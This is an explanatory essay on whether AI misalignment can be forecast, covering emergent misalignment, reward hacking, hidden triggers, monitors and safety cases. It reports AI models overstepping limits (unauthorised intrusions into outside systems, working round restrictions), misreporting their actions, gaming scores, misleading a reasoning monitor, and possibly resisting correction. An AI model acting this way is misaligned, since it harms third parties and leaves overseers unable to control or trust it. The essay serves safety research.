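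As a control, Betley and colleagues trained another model on examples in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. They found no emergent misalignment in this model. So insecure code alone was apparently not enough to cause it, and the result depended on whether giving the code to the user was wrong.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) say in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues discovered this effect by accident. A forecaster might have expected the model to write insecure code in other programming languages, or perhaps to become careless in general. The model also praised Nazis, which was much harder to foresee.

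Once the effect was known, other researchers could look for it deliberately, and they produced it in models from several companies by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial advice raised the rate of misaligned answers given by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%. Another researcher found some misalignment even after training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

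### Which models, and how badly

The strength of the effect in a particular model has been harder to predict. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found more misbehaviour on all six of its tests, with the largest increase, 23.1 percentage points, in deception. Results were less consistent for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt in which only 2 of 12 such models became misaligned every time the researchers repeated the training.

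The effect can even change direction. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) took copies of a model saved at different points in its original training and fine-tuned each on the same insecure code. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly from earlier copies to later ones. The researchers suspect that the internal representations behind this generalisation can suddenly break or recover during training.

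Minor details of the data matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later found that much of this effect came from a difference in response length. When they matched the lengths and kept the content the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall misalignment rates could behave very differently, and that a low rate could conceal a large change in one kind of behaviour. Someone might therefore predict the rate correctly and still be wrong about the form the misalignment takes.

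### Permission to cheat

Researchers in the insecure code experiments chose harmful examples on purpose. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported a similar effect from reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Their model learned to do this during reinforcement learning on programming tasks and became misaligned more broadly. This is closer to what could happen by accident, because a developer can leave a flaw in a test without meaning to reward cheating.

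The study also tested inoculation prompting, which adds a statement to the training prompts that makes the behaviour acceptable, for example by saying that reward hacking is allowed on these tasks. The model can still learn to cheat on them, but cheating no longer means going against what people want. Anthropic has used the technique in training its production models.

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) confirmed that inoculation prompting can prevent misbehaviour on standard tests, but found that some of the misbehaviour was only hidden. It returned when they put the inoculation statement in a later prompt, and also when they used harmless statements with a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Training on examples that came from the model itself or included written reasoning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

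They also repeated the original study's control condition, in which a model trained on insecure code for educational purposes had seemed to behave well. This time they trained a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, and it gave misaligned answers at a significant rate when told that a question was for educational purposes. The original researchers had tested for this failure, but not with questions worded in a way that would reveal it.

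Dubiński and colleagues were more successful at predicting where hidden misalignment would appear. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them harmless and 20% fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. Before testing it, they wrote pairs of questions, one ordinary and one about the sea. None of the model's answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When the user asked about making a quick buck, 0% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% when the question was about the maritime industry.

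The same approach worked with insecure code. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3%. On average, more insecure code led to more misaligned answers with the Python formatting, but not on every question. For instance, when the researchers offered to grant the model one wish, its misaligned answers sometimes became less common as the share of insecure code went up. They repeated the training with several random seeds and concluded that this was not noise.

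### Forecasts from a model's internal activity

Researchers have since tried to predict these side effects before training a model. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are one of the best-known tools for this. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers called activations. To build a persona vector for a trait such as flattery, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that show its opposite, then subtract the average activations:

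*v* = mean activations (trait) − mean activations (opposite)

The result is a direction in the space of activations. If training examples would push the model in that direction, developers can expect the trait to strengthen.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested persona vectors and four other methods on a larger problem. They took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then trained four base models to follow one value at a time, for 49 of the values, and measured how each model's support for all 66 changed. If a model chose the action favoured by some value in a share *a* of test cases before training and *a*′ afterwards, the effect was

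*G* = (*a*′ − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if support rose, and (*a*′ − *a*) / *a* if it fell

For example, suppose that training a model to be more cautious raises its support for honesty from 60% to 80% of cases. This closes half of the gap to 100%, so *G* is 0.5. If support falls to 30% instead, *G* is −0.5.

For each pair of values, the forecast was the similarity between their representations. Liu and colleagues compared forecasts with results using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts put the effects in the right order and 0 if they are no better than chance. The best methods that used activations, a group that includes persona vectors, scored 0.45. Comparing written descriptions of the values scored only 0.05. No similarity-based method could have scored above about 0.89, because similarity gives the same forecast in both directions, whereas training on caution may affect honesty more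 than the reverse.

A correlation of 0.45 is useful but modest. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the forecast is right about which of two randomly chosen side effects is larger about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a correlation of 0.05, the figure is about 52%. So someone who reasons only from what a value means is likely to be bad at predicting what else will change when a model learns it.

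*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested a forecaster that can reason about more than definitions. The researchers described their training experiments to Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, and asked it to predict the side effects without seeing any results. Its best forecasts had a correlation of about 0.34 to 0.35 with the actual side effects. When they told it to assume that side effects would follow the links between traits in human psychology, the correlation was 0.32.

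That gives some support to the view that AI systems go wrong in human ways, but leaves most of the variation unexplained. All of Claude's forecasts, which were based on theory, were less accurate than those the researchers based on what similar training had done to other models.

### Forecasts for particular questions

Li and colleagues asked which questions would get harmful answers from a model after it had gone through emergent misalignment. They ran the original model on the training examples and on 822 test questions that it could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They then measured how far each question was from the average of the training examples. If *x* is the question's activations and *μ* is that average, the distance is

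*d* = 1 − cos(*x*, *μ*)

where the cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction. Questions close to the training examples should get more harmful answers.

Harmfulness tended to fall as distance increased. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between the two was −0.73, compared with almost zero for models without the harmful training. The researchers calculated each correlation from the averages of small groups of questions, which makes it stronger than it would be for individual questions. They also reported the layer that worked best, but many other layers gave a similar pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before the fine-tuning could predict detailed alignment scores afterwards.

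Li and colleagues concluded that emergent misalignment depends on the training data and is not simply the model adopting an evil personality. When they told models to act evil instead of training them on harmful examples, distance no longer consistently predicted the answers. They also rewrote advice in the training examples as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, and this cut misalignment by about half on average.

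Findings about one misaligned model may not apply to another. Li and colleagues studied a model trained on insecure code and found a direction in its activations that seemed to correspond to misalignment. When they removed that direction from a version of the same base model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28% instead of falling.

The forecasts also failed for small changes in wording. Adding a random word fragment or two to the end of a question could change the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100, and distance from the training data barely predicted these changes. A more detailed measure did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but Li and colleagues had fitted it to answers the model gave after its harmful training, so no one could have used it to predict the changes before that training.

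### Forecasts from innocent-looking data

Some training data can change a model in ways that seem unrelated to the data. *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used datasets that make a model favour pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had screened the examples to remove anything related to these subjects, and keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o detected no bias in the datasets.

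To predict the effect, Wang and colleagues averaged the untrained model's activations on the training examples. They multiplied this average by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations while it answered test questions about its favourite animal, place or leader. This imitates the data's influence without changing any parameters. These are the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B model.

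| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed almost all of the change, and the one for New York was in the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also made the model stop choosing New York, which Wang and colleagues leave to future work to explain. They tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, so even the successful forecasts relied partly on knowing the outcomes.

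A developer who saw the forecast for Reagan would at least have known to investigate, but would first have had to ask about Reagan. Persona vectors have the same limitation, since researchers have to name a trait before they can build a vector for it. Researchers can use these methods to estimate how likely a suspected failure is, but not to find out which failures to suspect.

### From one subject to another

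Forecasts are more accurate when researchers can already see part of the failure. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as home repairs. They did the same with excessive flattery. For each pair of subjects, the two rates followed approximately the same line across models and training settings:

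Φ⁻¹(rate on the new subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1, and 16% into about −1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on home repairs about 31% of the time. If the medical figure rose to 84%, the home-repair figure would be about 54%.

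Mukherjee and colleagues tested this by fitting the lines to four models and predicting the fifth. The predictions typically explained 94% of the variation for flattery and 67% for unsafe advice, where some models were much harder to predict than others. When they trained the models on advice about extreme sports and tested them on medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

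This is much better than the forecasts made from descriptions or activations, but the task was easier because the researchers were predicting how far a known failure would spread. They already knew which trait to measure, had seen how strongly the new model had learned it in one subject, and had results from other models in both subjects.

### How much detail researchers foresaw

| Level of detail | Foreseen, at least in part | Not foreseen |
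|---|---|---|
| The class of thing pursued | Agents would learn a proxy that the training setup had rewarded; after 2025, harmful examples on one subject could cause harm on others | That insecure code would make a model broadly misaligned in the first place |
| The particular thing done with the options available | Which questions would get harmful answers; how often unsafe advice would spread to a new subject; sea-related triggers | Which colour a maze agent would look for; which models would resist; triggers with the opposite meaning |
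| The thing chosen when almost anything is possible | No experiment tested this | No experiment tested this |

The game experiments support the critics who think people can foresee the class of a failure, but mostly because the designers had a proxy in mind. Emergent misalignment is better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. The researchers did not expect the result even though they had chosen the training data, and it differed greatly from what they had trained. However, other researchers could reproduce the effect with different data, and harmful answers were concentrated on questions resembling the training examples. Both findings count against the strongest version of Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

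Forecasts improved once people knew about a failure. Within about a year and a half, researchers went from finding emergent misalignment by accident to predicting much of its spread. But better forecasts of one failure did not always help predict the next, as the unexpected triggers for inoculated models show. Most of these forecasts were also about averages over many questions, whereas a developer worried about a single disastrous action would need to predict something much more specific.

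AI companies and outside testers also reported incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded the limits set for them, but these were not forecasting experiments.

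## What follows for building safer systems

The incidents of 2026 show how unpredictability affects developers. Anthropic investigated four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but thinks its checks probably still have other gaps.

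Anthropic found that the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing a task. It had already reported milder forms of both behaviours and doesn't regard this as a new kind of misalignment. But it did not foresee how severe they could become or which situation would bring them out.

### Why an unnamed failure still matters

Developers can only write tests and training examples for failures that somebody has thought of. A forecast that something unspecified will go wrong doesn't give them a specific problem to fix, but it should make them less confident that a system with no observed failures is safe.

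Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without a single failure. If the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use, we can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.1% of them. (The usual approximation is 3/*n* for *n* tests.) Now suppose that 1% of real situations are unlike any of the tests. The tests set no limit on how often the model fails there, so the most we can say is that its overall failure rate is below

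0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

Ten times as many tests of the same kind would lower this only to about 1.0%. The true rate may be much lower, because good behaviour often carries over to new situations, but we would need other evidence to know that.

More capable systems also have more options, so a restriction that stopped one model may not stop the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models usually gave up and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction. A newer model, built to work alone for very long periods, often kept looking for a way round it, and once found one after about an hour. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour.

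What developers should do also depends on how much they know about the form a failure will take. The forecasters Ana and Ben both thought failure 90% likely. A perfect fix for one wrong goal would lower Ana's estimate by at most 4.7 percentage points, but could lower Ben's by up to 70. A general safeguard that caught half of all failures, whatever their form, would lower either estimate by 45 points. Ana should therefore put most of her effort into general safeguards, while Ben has good reason to start by fixing the wrong goal he thinks most likely.

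### One try or many

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the development of AI into the time before it could win a conflict with humanity and the time after. Engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, when an AI can't kill everyone or resist changes to its goals. The ideas then have to work "after the gap, on the first try", because an AI that tried to kill everyone at that point would succeed. If nobody can predict what the AI will want under the new conditions, nobody can be sure that the first try will work, so Yudkowsky and Soares treat unpredictability as a reason to stop development.

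Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point out that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle range, where developers can observe and correct problems. Similarly, they argue that if people were genetically engineered to be smarter, the enhanced people could defeat everyone else after many generations, but there would be many chances to notice problems before then. They add that language models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

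Yudkowsky and Soares argue that slow AI growth would not help. They compare AIs to unfriendly dragons that people have tried to enslave, which will roast their owners once fully grown, however quickly they grew. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so we have no basis for knowing whether the speed of their growth matters.

Gradual growth doesn't remove the problem, because there would still be a first system that could win. But it could give developers a lot of practice beforehand, and the dispute is mostly about whether that practice would carry over to that system. Barnett and colleagues' examples may make this look easier than it is, because Microsoft is made up of people who mostly want to keep living in a functioning society, and enhanced humans would presumably inherit ordinary human feelings. An AI with unfamiliar drives might pass through the same middle range and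 reveal less about itself.

A commenter on the bear fat tasting took a position between the two, comparing AI development to driving in fog. A driver who can see only ten feet ahead needs to notice when the road turns, but doesn't need to know what kind of rocks lie at the bottom of a cliff a hundred feet further on. The commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that people who drive on without looking will eventually go over a cliff, and found it terrifying that anyone would drive too fast to stop within the distance they could see. But they thought it was just as mistaken to wait at the bottom of the mountain until the whole road was visible.

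| | Warning signs | Reversibility | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Some serious faults stay hidden until a system is very capable | Ends once an AI could win a conflict | Stop |
| Barnett and colleagues | Problems appear at intermediate stages | Developers can correct each stage before the next | Continue and adjust |
| The commenter | Dangers come into view in time if developers keep looking | Depends on the speed of development | Go no faster than you can stop |

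We can write the commenter's rule as an inequality. Let *v* be the speed at which AI abilities grow, *T* the time developers need to notice a problem and correct it, and *s* how far beyond present abilities their tests give reliable warning. Development is safe in this sense while

*v* × *T* < *s*

Suppose a system's abilities grow by 2 points a month (the units are invented), developers need 2 months to correct it, and tests give warning of a problem 6 points before it appears. The system gains 4 points in those 2 months, so developers can correct it in time. If growth doubles to 4 points a month, it gains 8 points and the warning comes too late.

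Nobody knows *s*. When tests find nothing, developers can't tell whether the model is safe or has a fault the tests can't detect. Anthropic's four incidents support both sides. They revealed the problem while the models were still correctable, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but only through real harm, after the tests had missed it. The correction was also incomplete. In a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time.

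### Measures for failures that developers can name

When training rewards the wrong behaviour, the most direct remedy is to change the rewards. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that OpenAI recommended in September 2026 that developers avoid rewarding cheating during reinforcement learning. People and AI agents would review the training data, and developers would adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit tests. This fits the behavioural selection model, in which an AI learns to cheat when cheating gets more reward. But a penalty works only on cheating that the grader detects, so an agent could learn to cheat in ways it misses. Penalties also don't address goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns the wrong goal even though the rewards were correct.

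Adding training cases can help. In the coin game, moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. Similarly, OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long tasks, so it trained them on this, and the resulting model stayed aligned for longer. Agents can now do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes one that reduced flattery, political bias and a type of jailbreak with little human help. In all of these cases somebody had already seen the failure, and a developer who believed that the agent in the coin game was pursuing the coin wouldn't have thought to move it.

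Tests for known types of failure can keep a faulty model from the public. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor in tests of deception and of staying within its authority. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model wasn't always honest about what it had done and would press on with tasks without asking permission.

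Passing such tests is weaker evidence if developers also use them to steer training. The blogger nostalgebraist describes a procedure in which developers run the same tests on many snapshots of a model, adjust the training in response, and release a snapshot once enough tests pass. Any released model will then pass, including one whose good behaviour is brittle. Suppose a badly aligned snapshot has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If developers test 40 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. (Real snapshots from one training run resemble each other, so the figure would be lower, but deliberately training towards the tests would push it up again.)

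### Measures that don't need a name

Varied training conditions make it harder for a proxy to succeed throughout training. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its models and found no single root cause. Even so, adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced the biased reasoning on a test that the exercises didn't include. This is encouraging because the improvement didn't depend on finding the cause, but Anthropic could measure it only because it had already identified the behaviour.

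Developers can vary the training data only in ways they think of. The developers of the imaginary social assistant could have included hundreds of restaurants, cities and kinds of friend, and still have left out a pandemic in which meeting anyone was dangerous.

Open-ended audits look for bad behaviour in situations nobody listed beforehand. One method, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* calls abstractive red-teaming, searches for categories of user request that reliably make a model violate its intended character. Auditors need to know how the model should behave, but they don't have to predict what will make it misbehave.

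An audit can also cover what a model has already done. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The search found no other cases as serious as those four. This is reassuring about those records, but an earlier, smaller search had overlooked the records containing the fourth incident. Reviewing records also finds harm only after it has happened.

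A system that detected unfamiliar situations could pause or request help before acting. Researchers can measure how far a question is from a model's training data, but in the experiments on emergent misalignment this distance barely predicted the effect of small changes in wording. Anthropic's investigation suggests that a second observer may notice a problem that the model doing the work has explained away. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, without the task history, and they were much more likely than the original copy to recognise a real system.

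That observer needs some independence from the model. Anthropic found that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, did catch this behaviour. A detector also has to allow harmless novelty, since nearly every user brings something new. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitoring cautious, then had to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

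A system that accepts correction would let developers repair faults they had not foreseen. Anthropic's evidence on this is mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that it was unauthorised. Mythos 5 stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. An internal research model stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real, but usually continued when Anthropic re-ran the episode from earlier points.

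Models also learn their willingness to accept correction, so it could generalise wrongly like any other goal. A model might defer to its developers in every test, then resist once it has an option it never had before. People may also weaken human oversight themselves. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that competition will push companies to remove it wherever it no longer adds anything to the work. If he is right, fewer and fewer people could be in a position to correct an AI, even if it would accept every correction.

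Staged deployment limits how much harm an unforeseen failure can do while developers learn about it. OpenAI first gave a limited group of its own staff access to the long-running model. When the model misbehaved in ways the tests had missed, OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the following weeks.

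Developers can apply the same idea to training. OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and ran smaller ones first to see how the models behaved, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This is close to the approach that follows from the fog comparison.

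Stages help only if a failure in the first one is survivable. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reflects this in its criteria for which dangerous capabilities are worth preparing for in advance. One is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", so reacting afterwards would be too late. The framework also requires the risk to be plausible and measurable, but a danger nobody has thought of can't meet either condition.

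### Ten failures with a score

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study they did in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. It tested whether AI agents could do the work of alignment researchers by having them try to repair ten known failures, including deception, flattery, power-seeking and reward hacking.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. On each benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

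*c*ᵦ = (scoreᵦ − baselineᵦ) / (1 − baselineᵦ)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which for *n* benchmarks is (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*). For example, shares of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.43, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5. A method that achieves nothing on one benchmark scores zero overall. This discourages agents from improving a model on one benchmark at the expense of the rest. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead, the improvement didn't generalise.

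The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents knew nothing about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the untrained model in almost all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios and holds long conversations with another to draw out bad behaviour. For deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers.

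Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with humans was uneven. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The repairs may also have weakened instruction following. Scores for it fell in all ten cases, though each fall was within the margin of error.

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent re-ran a method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating produced a method that they reported. Agents that wanted reward more strongly might hide their cheating better.

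The study provides good evidence that AI can repair failures people have already described and learned to measure, but much less evidence that it can repair failures nobody has identified. The hidden benchmarks changed the dataset, the format or the scenario, but each still measured the failure that the agents were trying to fix. Even the Petri tests were only partly open-ended, because the researchers told the auditing model which type of failure to look for. Chen and colleagues list unknown failures among the limits of their approach, since an agent can't work on a failure that has no benchmark.

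A more informative experiment would have agents work on nine failures and then measure a tenth they hadn't been told about. If the tenth also improved, that would suggest that the repairs strengthen good behaviour in general. The study didn't do this. In its later experiments, agents worked on all ten failures together, partly because reducing one can make another worse. In one of these experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is impressive for about 60 hours of work, but if repairs can worsen other behaviour on the list, they could presumably also worsen behaviour that isn't on it.

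Automated repair could still help with unforeseen failures once somebody notices them. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so they could shorten *T*, the time from noticing a problem to correcting it. They would not extend *s*, the distance at which developers can see a problem coming. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each test of a repair would also take days.

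### A safety case before training

All of these measures leave open who has to prove what. If a company will delay a training run only when critics can name a failure, it will never delay one over a failure that nobody can foresee. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee is probably out of reach for AI, but that a safety case should give a clear argument that others can check and, ideally, a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

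*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how developers might argue that an AI is safe to use. They would train the AI through debates meant to teach it honesty. They would then have to show four things: that it had become good at debating, that a good debater is mostly honest, that it would not become much less honest during deployment, and that its users could tolerate some errors. An unforeseen change in the AI's goals could undermine the third claim, so the sketch has developers keep training it after deployment. The fourth claim allows for some failures that nobody foresaw, provided no single one is disastrous.

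OpenAI proposed on 29 September 2026 that companies should prepare safety cases before training the most capable models. Its guidelines cover reinforcement learning and address alignment, containment and monitoring. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a serious alert in time. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

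Some parts of a safety case don't depend on knowing an AI's goals. A model with no route to the internet can't attack outside systems over it, whatever its goals are. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. OpenAI also said that frontier training should take place without live internet access, because it could not yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm. It has teams of its strongest models try to break out of this isolation, which tests it against the abilities it has to contain. But a model needs some access to the outside world to be useful, and OpenAI accepts that alignment matters more as that access grows.

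Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal but doubted that carrying out all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries that it tends to list risks, because the most important risk may be one that nobody has listed. The guidelines do include "pre-mortems", in which people imagine beforehand how a run might go wrong, but these still depend on what people can imagine. Mowshowitz would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it or the AI gave up for tactical reasons, so that developers would get more warnings before anything harmful happened.

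OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later also proposed common limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Such limits would work without a forecast of the AI's goals, but they require a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning.

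### Which measures the evolutionary argument supports

Evolution most clearly supports varied training. Human drives stopped reliably promoting reproduction when conditions changed, so developers who want a system to keep its goal under new conditions should vary the training conditions as much as possible. The human example also supports testing a system again whenever it gains new options, since contraception and artificial sweeteners revealed things about human drives that ancestral behaviour had not. This favours staged deployment, at least as a way of finding faults. If Pope is right that evolution is a very poor model for AI training, this support is weak, but the coin game and OpenAI's long-running model are independent evidence for the same measures.

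We can learn much less about correction from the human example. Natural selection can't inspect a brain, imagine a future environment or pause while it fixes a problem, so human history doesn't show how well an attentive developer would do. The commenter who proposed the fog comparison noted that a very long time passed between the first livestock and widespread ice cream. Nobody was monitoring human diets to protect genetic fitness during that time, but an observer could have noticed where those diets were heading.

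The case for audits, monitors and systems that accept correction therefore rests on evidence from AI itself. So does the case for targeted tests and changes to rewards, which work best if developers can foresee more than the evolutionary argument suggests. Containment and safety cases come from ordinary engineering, and would make sense even for a dangerous machine that had no goals.

The case for stopping rests only partly on evolution. The claim that developers get only one try depends on how powerful an AI becomes, how quickly, and whether people could still switch it off. Human evolution provides no evidence about any of these.
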